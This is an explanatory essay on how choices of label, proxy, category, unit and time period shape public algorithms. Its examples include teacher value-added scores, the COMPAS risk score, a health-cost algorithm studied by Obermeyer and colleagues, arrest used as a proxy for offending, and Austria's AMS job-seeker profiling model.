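# The politics of measurement in public algorithms: how choices in data collection decide what gets counted

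## What does it mean for a public algorithm to measure people?

A public algorithm is a computerised rule or statistical model that a public body uses to make or inform decisions about people or places. Some are short rules, such as an income limit in a benefits office's software. Others are statistical models that use thousands of past cases to estimate how likely something is to happen in a new one. Abigail Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan, two professors of information, write in The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Governance in AI* that agencies use such systems for tasks such as looking for fraud, deciding on benefits, rating teachers and ranking nursing homes.

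Most of these systems run on administrative data, which are records that officials make while running a public service rather than for research or prediction. Hospitals write bills to get paid, and police officers write reports to account for the incidents they attend. When an agency later uses the bills to judge how ill a patient is, or the reports to judge how dangerous a street is, it is using the records for a purpose they were not designed for.

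### From a phone call to a score

An invented case shows how many people affect the result. A city council runs a telephone line for anyone who is worried about an older resident. It can make forty home visits a week and uses a model to choose whom to visit first. One Monday a woman rings about her neighbour, a 78-year-old widower who fell on the stairs of their building at the weekend. She adds that he also fell in the winter and hardly goes out any more.

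The event here is a fall, and most falls are never officially recorded. The council has a record of this one because a neighbour noticed it and phoned, and because the council chose to build its records from phone calls. An equally frail man whose neighbours do not phone has no record. The council could have asked doctors to report falls, or sent someone to visit every resident over 75, and either method would have covered a different set of people.

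A call screener fills in a form with a menu headed "main concern" and four options: health, safety, housing and other. A fall on a staircase with a broken light fits any of the first three. The screener picks housing, because that will get the light repaired, and types the rest into a notes box. The screener makes this choice while other callers wait, using categories set by whoever designed the form.

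The database stores the menu entry as a code, with a date and a personal number. It also stores the notes, but the model does not use free text. Somebody also chose the unit that each row of data describes, which in this system is the person. While the man's wife was alive, social workers opened two files about the couple's difficulties at home, both in her name. Counting by person therefore gives the widower only one contact with the council, although his household has had three.

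The model's developers then turn the codes into features, the recorded items the model uses to make its prediction. One feature is the number of health contacts in the past twelve months. For the widower it is zero, because nobody reported his fall in the winter and Monday's call was coded as housing.

The developers must also choose an outcome for the model to predict. The council wants to reach the people in greatest need, but its records have no column for need. The developers settle on emergency admission to a city hospital within six months of a call, which they can look up for everyone callers reported over the past five years. An outcome that developers take from past data and train a model to predict is called a label. The model gives the widower a score of 4 out of 10, based on the combinations of features that tended to come before an admission.

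Within two days, staff visit everyone who scores 7 or more. They send everyone else, including the widower, a letter. The council chose 7 because of its budget and would have set the cut-off lower with money for more visits. Jacobs and Mulligan say an agency should ask the public about choices like this one, where it turns a vague word into a fixed number or prefers one kind of mistake to another.

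Nobody in the story miscalculated, but the same fall could have led to a visit if the menu, unit or label had been different. People made most of these choices before any software ran, which is why the researchers Kathleen Pine and Max Liboiron argue that politics enters before data reach the computer.

### Height, and errors that differ between groups

The vocabulary for analyzing such a chain comes from the quantitative social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought it to the study of computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness*. They began with a person's height, which seems too simple to need it.

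Even height calls for some decisions. Shoes and hair do not usually count, though they may matter to somebody designing a doorway. For a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may be the more useful figure. Once people have agreed on what to measure, each reading still comes out slightly wrong, because the ruler tilts or the eye slips. Jacobs and Wallach write this as

measurement = true height + error

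When errors are as often too high as too low and average zero, repeating the measurement helps. If a single height reading is typically off by 1 centimetre, the average of a hundred independent readings is typically off by 1 millimetre, and taking more readings tends to bring the average closer to the true height.

Now let the heights come from dating websites. Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Catalina Toma and colleagues, who found that both men and women overstate their height there, and that men do so more often and by more. The error now has two parts:

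measurement = true height + typical overstatement in the person's group + random error

Averaging removes only the random part of the error. Suppose, with made-up figures, that men add 2 centimetres to the height in their profiles and women add 1. Men and women who are all 175 centimetres tall will appear on average as 177 and 176, and a million more profiles will only make the false difference look more certain. An analyst can't find this error from the profiles alone; somebody has to measure at least some of the same people.

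Measurement errors can affect who gets help from a public service. Suppose a council helps everyone whose measured need reaches 10, but its records understate need by 2 points for residents who speak the local language badly and so call less often. These residents must have a true need of 12 to receive the help that others receive at 10. If developers train a model to predict this measured need, the understated measure becomes the model's label. Statisticians call this label bias, meaning that the label differs from the true outcome in a way that varies between groups. The model will reproduce the understatement, and checking its predictions against the same label will not reveal the error.

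### Constructs and stand-ins

Height can be checked with a tape measure, but no such instrument exists for need, poverty, risk or good teaching. Jacobs and Wallach call such a thing a construct, meaning something people want to know but cannot observe directly. An operationalisation is the rule that turns the construct into something people can record and compute, and a proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for it.

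Their simplest example is socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. An analyst might use income as a proxy for status and treat the two as equal. This assumes that status rises in step with income and that the income figure is correct. The first assumption fails for an artist who has a fortune but earns almost nothing, and the second fails when a pay record is wrong.

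In the council's case, need is the construct and hospital admission is the proxy. Admission is also the label, and the count of health contacts is a feature. The operationalisation is the whole rule that leads from need to admission, including the six-month period and the choice of hospitals. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms that critics blame on algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its operationalisation, and that computer scientists overlook the mismatch because they tend to treat the two as the same thing.

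Separating the definition of a concept from its measurement also helps to sort out disagreements. Two councillors may agree that "need" means danger to health but differ over whether hospital admissions record it well, and data can help them. If only one of them counts loneliness as need, they disagree about values. Jacobs and Wallach want people to have that second kind of argument openly, in words that those affected can follow, because a formula hides it.

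### How to test a measure

A fuller example is the Education Value-Added Assessment System, or EVAAS, a product of the software company SAS that many American school districts have used to rate teachers. The construct is teacher effectiveness and the proxy is the change in pupils' test scores. In the version for pupils who take tests in consecutive grades, the formula is roughly

pupil's score = average score + sum of (share of teaching time × effect of each present and past teacher) + error

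Each teacher's estimate starts at the state or district average and moves only as evidence builds up. The formula has no term for a student's illness, a change of address or a parent who helps with homework, so the overall effect of such things on a class can end up in the teacher's estimate.

Jacobs and Wallach set out one main test of reliability and seven tests of construct validity. A measure is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, and it has construct validity to the degree that it captures what its users claim it measures. Several examples below concern EVAAS or similar teacher scores. COMPAS is a risk score for defendants in American courts, and Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people on low incomes.

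| Test | Question | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the same case get the same result at another time? | A Universal Credit claimant's measured monthly income could change with the day on which the assessment month began. |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the construct, all of it and nothing else? | COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which leaves out crimes without an arrest and takes in false arrests. |
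| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher received a low score and excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up something else by accident? | EVAAS scores run lower in schools with more poor pupils, and may partly reflect who attends the school. |
| Predictive validity | Does it track related facts that are not part of it? | Black and white patients with the same predicted care costs did not have the same health. |
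| Hypothesis validity | Does it bear out what there is good reason to believe about the construct? | A poverty measure should show worse health among poorer people; low-income students from rich families will blur the pattern. |
| Consequential validity | What happens to people, and to the thing itself, once an agency uses the measure? | Teachers whose jobs depend on test scores teach to the test. |

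The evidence behind these entries is uneven. Both stories about individual teachers come from *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a 2016 book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. They prove that a score can go badly wrong but are little evidence of how often it does. The pattern across schools is stronger evidence, since Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and Tray Geiger found it consistently, and also found it for schools with more non-white pupils, English learners and pupils in special education. Better teachers may avoid those schools. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflect the inequalities around the school, which is plausible, but we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

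Predictive validity is easy to confuse with accuracy. Developers usually judge a model by how well it predicts the label in new cases. The council's model could forecast every hospital admission correctly and still put the widower in the wrong place, if need includes eating badly and seeing nobody. Agreement with other measures can mislead in a similar way, because two risk scores based on arrests will tend to agree regardless of what arrests leave out.

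Jacobs and Wallach treat the validity of a measure as a matter of degree, with no set threshold, and the people who use the measure have to give reasons for considering it valid.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that counting is political is much older than machine learning in government. Mennicken and Salais (2022), in *The New Politics of Numbers*, point to a 1989 American collection by William Alonso and Paul Starr, *The Politics of Numbers*, and to a group around Alain Desrosières at the French national statistics office, who examined the classifications behind their own office's figures. Desrosières (2008), in *La statistique, outil de gouvernement et outil de preuve*, argued that to quantify is to agree on a convention and then to measure. The Eiffel Tower had a height before anyone measured it, whereas intelligence had no number until psychologists agreed on the conventions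 of the intelligence quotient. Over time, people forget the convention, treat the number as the thing itself, and begin to act on it. The philosopher Ian Hacking traced this effect in new categories of people. Desrosières added that even comparison is a political act, because putting nobles and commoners on one scale already assumes that they are comparable.

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers*, and again in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), that officials turn to numbers and impersonal rules when others do not trust their judgement. In the United States, cost-benefit analysis developed within the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. Railways and power companies, which disliked the competition, attacked the Corps's figures in Congress.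 A rival federal bureau used its own method to assess plans for the Kings River in California and reached a contradictory result, starting a dispute that lasted more than ten years. Such conflicts led to uniform methods, which took away some of the agencies' freedom to decide.

The political scientist James C. Scott argues that a state must simplify local life before it can count anything. In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), which summarizes his book *Seeing Like a State*, he uses "legibility" to mean that a stranger can read local life from an office. Permanent surnames and land registers served this purpose, as did the French tax on doors and windows, which let an assessor estimate the size of a house from the street. Householders responded by building with fewer openings, and Scott holds that country people's health suffered for more than a century. In *Sorting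 Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied categories, from medical diagnoses to racial classification under apartheid. They wrote that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They considered this unavoidable and not bad in itself, but dangerous, especially because people stop noticing categories that work smoothly.

### Whether a chosen convention is an arbitrary one

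Desrosières denied that his view makes measurement subjective, or one number as good as another, even though people choose the categories, the units and the outcome. Di Fiore, Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues (2022) note in *The Challenge of Quantification* that he sided neither with pure realism, on which numbers simply reflect the world, nor with the view that they are wholly a social construction.

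Scott's example of a small road in Connecticut shows why the objection fails. The road joins the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so residents of each town know from the name where it goes. But several other towns nearby have a Durham Road of their own, and an injured driver who gives that name to an ambulance dispatcher may bleed to death while the dispatcher works out which one is meant. The road is Route 77 on state maps. Officials could have chosen another number, but Route 77 is still plainly the better name for sending an ambulance, though it may well be the worse one for a resident giving directions to a friend.

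In the nineteenth century, American asylums advertised cure rates of 90 per cent for recent cases. Porter (2012), in *Funny Numbers*, describes how the asylum director Pliny Earle re-examined such figures in 1877. One superintendent had left patients who died out of the calculation. Asylums also counted discharges, while readers assumed the figures counted people, so a patient who relapsed and recovered again was recorded as a second cure. One of Earle's former patients had entered the asylum 59 times in 29 years and left it as recovered 46 times. Counting all 59 admissions is right for a manager planning beds, but counting 46 recoveries by one person misleads a family that wants to know whether the asylum cures people, even if every count depends on conventions.

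Part of the trouble is that "objective" can mean either true or impersonal, a distinction Porter draws, and a rule can be impersonal and wrong. The Universal Credit software applied the same rule to everybody, a rolling month that began when each person submitted a claim, and it could still count two months' wages as one month's. Impersonal rules do have value. Porter remarks that if tax officials used their own judgement to decide what each citizen ought to pay, people would soon suspect them of abusing their power. Numbers can also help people whom officials overlook, and Mennicken and Salais complain that recent critics often forget how people have used statistics to press their own claims.

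A convention can therefore be better or worse for a stated purpose. Tests of reliability and validity can show which, but they cannot determine what the purpose should be. If the council defines need as the risk of a hospital stay, its analysts can check how well their model finds the people at risk. The councillors still have to decide whether a lonely man who will probably stay out of hospital should wait behind a sociable man who will probably be admitted, and defend that decision to the people who ring.

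## How does the choice of outcome decide who counts as needy or dangerous?

Suppose the councillors settle their argument and agree that a lonely man counts as being in need. Their developers still cannot train a model using that definition, because the council's data has no column for loneliness. During training, the software compares its predictions with the label in each past case and adjusts the weight of each feature to make the errors as small as possible, so every past case must have an entry in the same column.

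Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants software to pick good sales staff. The firm would like personable people, but it has never recorded that quality and would struggle to define it. It does have sales figures, and if it trains a model on those, "good" applicants become the ones with the highest predicted sales. This choice of outcome can hurt one group more than another even if nobody intends it. The group may do worse on the chosen outcome than on another that would have served the firm equally well. The firm may also have recorded the outcome less accurately for that group, or the features it has may predict the outcome less well for them.

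### How teams settle on a label

Passi and Barocas also report how one team made such a choice. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American internet company and followed a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its managers asked the data scientists to improve the quality of the leads so dealers would keep buying.

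Staff had different ideas of quality until they agreed that a good lead was a person whom the dealer could finance. Dealers had different rules, so the task became predicting which dealer would lend to which person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. Suppliers used overlapping ranges, such as 451 to 500 and 476 to 525. Business analysts then said that people with a score above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so a good lead came to mean a person with a score above 500. Too many people fell between 476 and 525, the model did little better than chance, and the company halted the project.

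Each step was reasonable, yet together they changed who stood to get a loan. Matching people to dealers would have given nearly everyone a chance with somebody. The cut-off at 500 would have excluded everyone below it, even if dealers had lent to such people in the past. But a model trained on dealers' decisions would have copied any prejudice in them, and Passi and Barocas do not call either version fairer. The team based its choices on the data it had and what more data would cost, and never debated them in terms of fairness.

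CarCorp is a single private company. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) looks closer to public services, drawing on interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and health care. They weighed the validity of a label against how well a model could predict it, how easily they could explain it, whether other institutions could use it, and what it would cost. They often compromised on validity, but much less on prediction. One used an AUC of 0.7 as the threshold for going ahead with a project. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random person who had the outcome higher than a random person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Another set out to predict complications of diabetes, found heart disease too hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to measurements already among the model's inputs.

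Model builders often put predictive performance ahead of validity, understandably, since they can report performance as a single number but have to argue for validity. One interviewee, however, abandoned an accurate model for coeliac disease because only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everybody.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

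American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give very ill patients extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product. The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. Government agencies and non-profit hospitals were using similar models.

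Some invented figures show what can go wrong. Two groups have ten patients each. In both groups, one patient has one chronic illness, one has two, and so on up to ten, so the groups are equally ill. Hospitals spend $2,000 a year per illness on patients in group A but $1,500 on those in group B, who find it harder to get to a clinic. The programme has six places.

If staff rank patients by number of illnesses, each group gets three places. If they rank patients by cost, the places go as follows.

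| Place | Group | Illnesses | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | $20,000 |
| 2 | A | 9 | $18,000 |
| 3 | A | 8 | $16,000 |
| 4 | B | 10 | $15,000 |
| 5 | A | 7 | $14,000 |
| 6 | B | 9 | $13,500 |

Group A now has four places and group B two, and a patient with seven illnesses has displaced one with eight. Every cost in the table is correct, and a model that predicted costs perfectly would produce the same list, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would find nothing wrong. The auditor could see the problem by comparing the health of people with equal costs. Just below the cut-off, at $12,000, the patient from A has six illnesses and the patient from B has eight.

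Obermeyer and colleagues studied scores, claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, where the hospital began to put patients forward automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. A count of illnesses is only a proxy for need, but blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that the Black patients were in worse health. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients.

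All these patients had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, work and childcare, and that doctors may treat Black patients differently or Black patients may trust doctors less. They cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care offered.

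To estimate the gap's effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their label, and examined the 3 per cent of patients each ranked highest.

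| Label | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that wants only to find expensive patients has some reason to prefer the first row, and the programme did aim partly to save money. But such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so even a hospital concerned only with saving money might choose the second. Doctors did little to correct the scores. The hospital asked them to consider patients above the 55th percentile. Of the people who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if staff had chosen at random from people with similar scores.

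The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758. This test on the company's data doesn't show how many patients later got a place. The researchers kept working with the company unpaid and offered free help to others, according to *Research Insights*, published by NIHCM, the foundation that paid for the study. Eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. The Society had compared ten leading products by how well they predicted cost.

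### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

The researchers could check the scores against medical records, but courts have no comparable record of who commits crimes. The COMPAS score, which courts in Broward County, Florida, used, counts any new arrest within two years as reoffending, whether for a misdemeanor or a felony. An arrest for a minor offence therefore counts the same as one for armed robbery, although a judge who asks whether a defendant is dangerous is presumably thinking of crimes like the robbery. Arrests also depend partly on officials' decisions, as do removals of children into foster care, which some child-protection models predict.

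*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60 per cent of Americans live in places that use tools of this kind in pretrial decisions.

Both sides in the best-known dispute about COMPAS judged its scores against re-arrest. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of about 7,000 defendants with the new charges they faced over two years, which *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as the algorithm's own benchmark. Among defendants with no new charge, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a higher-risk score. Defenders of COMPAS answered that a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for both groups. Mathematicians then showed that an imperfect score cannot pass both tests if the groups have different re-arrest rates.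 In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) object that much of the research that followed treats re-arrest as an accurate measure of reoffending. A score that passes either test when checked against re-arrest may fail it when checked against actual offending.

### When more information makes a prediction worse

Katherine Beckett and colleagues found that Seattle police concentrated on certain places, and so arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did the same. Such arrests can in turn steer future patrols. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove that giving a model an extra feature can do harm when the label it is trained to predict, such as arrest, is biased. Developers commonly assume that an extra feature can only help, since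 the software will ignore it if it is useless, so they might tell the model where each person lives in the hope of correcting for uneven policing.

Their main example is a neighbourhood, and made-up numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose the average person on probation commits four offences a year in both Northside and Southside. Police make an arrest for half of the offences in Northside and a quarter of those in Southside. Last year they arrested Ana, who lives in Northside, and Ben, who lives in Southside, twice each.

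Ana's two arrests are average for Northside, so the best guess is that she commits the average four offences. Ben also has two arrests, but the average in Southside is one, which suggests that he offends more than most. At Southside's average ratio of arrests to offences, two arrests would correspond to eight offences. But he may also have been unlucky, so a sensible guess lies between four and eight, say six.

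| | Ana (heavily policed) | Ben (lightly policed) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Expected offences next year | 4 | 6 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2 | 1.5 |

A model that uses only past arrests gives Ana and Ben the same score. A model that also uses their neighbourhood ranks Ana higher. She is more likely than Ben to be arrested, but not more likely to offend. The second model still looks more accurate when the developer tests both on next year's arrests.

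The general rule concerns people who are alike on all the other features. If the new feature goes up with the proxy but down with the true outcome among such people, or the reverse, the developer should leave it out. In symbols, with "Cov" for covariance, which is positive when two things tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, the neighbourhood case is

Cov(policing, future arrest | past arrests) > 0

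Cov(policing, future offending | past arrests) < 0

The proof uses mean squared error and assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the new feature. The usual advice to add more data holds when the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features.

An analyst can calculate the first covariance from the records, but the second requires knowing who offends. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had real re-arrest data for 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county, but they had to simulate the offending. Leaving out location gave better predictions when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and record, while including it gave better predictions when they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more. So a developer cannot decide from the theorem alone whether a court's model should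 use location, and also needs an assumption about behaviour that the arrest data cannot confirm.

The same researchers had better evidence in health care, where they could check predictions against later illness. Using an artificial copy of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, they trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. An agency that has only a poor label may therefore do better by removing features. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) shows that statisticians can sometimes improve predictions further by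 modelling the gap between the proxy and the true outcome, but they need to know a good deal about that gap.

### Whether arrests for violence are better evidence

Defenders of risk scores reply that police choose where to look for drugs, but usually hear about a stabbing from somebody else and have less freedom to let the attacker go. Several researchers have therefore checked risk scores against arrests for violent crime only. To support this choice, they point out that the racial mix of violent offenders described by victims roughly matches the mix among people arrested.

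Fogliato and colleagues tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Every incident involved one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. The table shows the share of incidents that ended in an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
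| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Police arrested Black offenders less often than white offenders, the opposite of the gap that critics of COMPAS usually have in mind, and much of the difference comes from geography. Memphis police made an arrest in 26 per cent of simple assaults, and 89 per cent of the offenders there were Black. In and around Nashville, police made an arrest in 54 per cent, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Police may put less effort into assaults on Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may help them less, but the records can't be used to separate these explanations.

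The reply is partly right. For murder, arrest is a fairly good proxy and the racial gap is small. The gap is also small for rape, but police make an arrest in only about a quarter of the cases they know of, so a model trained on arrests will badly understate the risk from sex offenders. For assault, the same behaviour can lead to an arrest, and so count as reoffending, in one city but not in another. Since many victims never go to the police, the share of all offences that lead to an arrest is probably lower than the table shows.

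Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to include the crimes that police never hear of. They used national surveys that ask people about their own drug use and drunk driving, or about crimes they have suffered, to estimate how often each kind of offence leads to an arrest. They then calculated

crimes = arrests / arrest rate

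so that 30 arrests at a rate of one in ten imply 300 crimes. They spread the missing crimes across people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas, and worked out scores from four tools now in use, one of them British. Among people with similar arrest records, Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than white people. Among people with similar estimated crime records, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0 points. This second range is much less certain, because it applies national arrest rates to one county and depends on how the researchers shared out the crimes.

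The two studies seem to conflict, since one suggests that arrests understate violence by Black offenders relative to white ones, and the other suggests that scores overstate the risk from Black people. Part of the explanation may be that Zilka and colleagues counted drug offences and drunk driving, which police find mostly by looking for them. Anyone claiming that arrest data are biased for or against a group needs to specify the offence and the place. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) makes the same point about British tools. People call these tools objective because people with the same age, gender and arrest record get the same score, but this is reassuring only if people with the same record have behaved the same way.

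Researchers were still arguing about re-arrest in 2026. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) reports that a model's predictions on the COMPAS data separated people by race and by age almost as well as they separated them by re-arrest. It uses re-arrest only as an illustration and calls its suitability debatable. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) goes further. It responds to critics, who often say that making a score fairer makes it less accurate and so lets more dangerous people out. It argues that this supposed loss is in predicting re-arrest, a biased measure, and that a fairer score may be no worse at predicting crime. The logic is sound, but the paper also says that reliable figures exist only on who gets arrested, so nobody can directly measure how well either score predicts crime.

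*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores, places more trust in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as failing to appear in court or breaking the conditions of parole. A court knows who failed to appear. Breaches of parole are less clear-cut, since an officer who checks more often will find more of them. And a defendant may miss a hearing because he is hiding or because he forgot the date, so even a reliable prediction that he will miss one doesn't show a judge whether he will hurt somebody.

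## How do categories, units and time periods change who qualifies?

A clerk who records missed court dates has to decide whether arriving an hour late counts as missing one, and a developer has to decide how many months of records to count. Decisions like these can matter as much as the choice of outcome. Ian Hacking's history of child abuse shows that creating a category can itself have large consequences.

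### Child abuse before and after it had a name

In the early 1960s paediatricians in Denver described a pattern of injuries that they believed adults had inflicted on small children, and named it the battered-child syndrome. By 1965 child abuse was a medical category. Pine and Liboiron, in *The Politics of Measurement and Action*, repeat Hacking's figures for recorded cases in the United States, which rose from 7,000 in 1967 to 1.1 million in 1982 and 2.4 million in 1989.

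Recorded cases grew more than 340-fold in 22 years. Either adults were harming far more children, or their behavior had changed little and officials were counting more of it.

There is good evidence that the counting of child abuse changed. Pleck (1987), in *Pediatric Awakening*, reports that every state passed a reporting law between 1963 and 1967, usually after paediatricians had lobbied for one. A doctor who might once have set a child's broken arm and kept quiet now had to notify the authorities. In 1973 Congress voted $85 million for trial programmes over four years and set up a national centre on child abuse. Pleck adds that public attention led to more reports and more unfounded investigations, so part of the growth in reports did not reflect actual abuse.

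The category of child abuse also widened. Pine and Liboiron point out that it put beatings, wilful neglect, sexual abuse and incest under one name, as if they were one kind of thing. Hacking wrote that people still did many of the same vile things to children as they had a century earlier, while the idea of child abuse had been changing constantly for thirty years.

The larger rise in reporting could still hide a real rise or fall in abuse. Researchers cannot detect such a change from the records, because the laws and definitions that produced them kept changing. They would need a measure that the new category had not affected. One option is to ask people born in different decades identical questions about their childhood, although people who grew up with the term may remember the same events differently.

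The figure for 1967 was hardly more accurate than the one for 1989, since it was probably a severe undercount, and someone was more likely to intervene for the children behind the later reports. But a developer who trains a child-protection model on many years of records may be mixing cases that staff classified under different definitions, and the model will treat a change in the definition as a change in families.

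Some professionals create categories to make a harm visible. Pine and Liboiron describe campaigners who wanted American hospitals to take deaths in childbirth seriously. Death certificates often gave a cause such as cardiac arrest, and the total was small enough for many doctors to dismiss. The manager of one hospital's blood bank told Pine that gunshot wounds were "the real emergencies". Health professionals were therefore developing a second measure to count women who nearly died, such as those who survived a severe haemorrhage. It was based on how many units of blood each woman received.

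### How Austria sorted its job seekers

In 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced a model that would help decide how much support each unemployed person received. The agency had not published the whole model, so Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, pieced together how it worked from technical papers, official reports and the agency's answers to questions. The model sorted people into three groups.

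| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A (high) | More than 66% chance of at least 90 days' work in the next 7 months | Less, since they should find work anyway |
| B (medium) | Everyone else | Most of the training budget |
| C (low) | Less than 25% chance of at least 180 days' work in the next 24 months | Less training, with an outside organisation taking over their supervision |

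What counts as "finding work" depends on these time limits. In an invented example, Mira gets a 90-day contract at a ski hotel two months after she registers and is unemployed again when it ends. Jonas takes five months to find a job, but it is permanent. Seven months after registering, Mira counts as a success because she has worked 90 days, while Jonas counts as a failure because he has worked only about 60. Over 24 months, Jonas counts as a success, but so does Mira if she works a second winter, even though she has been out of work for 18 of those months.

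Synthesis, the company that built the model, wrote that the AMS had chosen the time limits. Neither explained the choice, and the Austrian Ombudsman Board criticised both for this. Synthesis first explained the percentage cut-offs as the result of a statistical procedure that balanced the two kinds of correct prediction. The AMS later stated that it had set them so that doubtful cases would land in group B, where a mistake would harm a job seeker less.

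The agency's score used ten items, according to a later court judgment: age group, gender, citizenship group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupation, earlier career, the regional labour market and the length of the current spell of unemployment. Most of these were coarse. The AMS had a list of nine occupational groups, but the model reduced them to production or services, and it recorded health impairment only as yes or no. To measure the regional labour market, it compared how many people registered as unemployed at the person's local office with how many left unemployment for a job. Two people in neighbouring districts of Vienna could therefore get different scores while applying for the same vacancies.

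The model added up points for each item and converted the total into a chance between 0 and 1:

chance of work = 1 / (1 + e^(−total points))

In the version that Synthesis published, being a woman took 0.14 off the total. This changes the chance of work only slightly, but near a cut-off it can move a woman into a group that gets more help or one that gets less. If a man has a 68 per cent chance of work, a woman who is identical on every other item has 65 per cent. He goes into group A and she goes into group B, which gets more help. If the long-term model made the same deduction, a man with a 27 per cent chance would go into group B and the matching woman, with 24 per cent, would go into group C, which gets less help.

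Care duties lowered the score only for women. The head of the AMS said this was because caring for children or relatives had hardly any observed effect on men's chances. A father raising his children alone would lose no points, because the model scores him like the average Austrian father.

### Whether an accurate description can justify the decision

The AMS defended these variables by pointing to the "harsh reality" of the labour market. If employers are less willing to hire women, foreigners and people in poor health, a model that left this out would give such people false hope and might deny them help. This is a serious argument. Deleting gender from the model could have put a woman whose real chances were 65 per cent into group A, where she would have received less support.

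Allhutter and colleagues reply that the description was selective. Austrian law also let the AMS collect data on how employers recruit, but the agency did not use this data in the model. When firms turn away older women, the model records this as a characteristic of the women. It also applies the category's average to everyone in it, although employers in some trades prefer women. The AMS admitted that it left out social skills because they were hard to measure, yet it measured health with a single checkbox.

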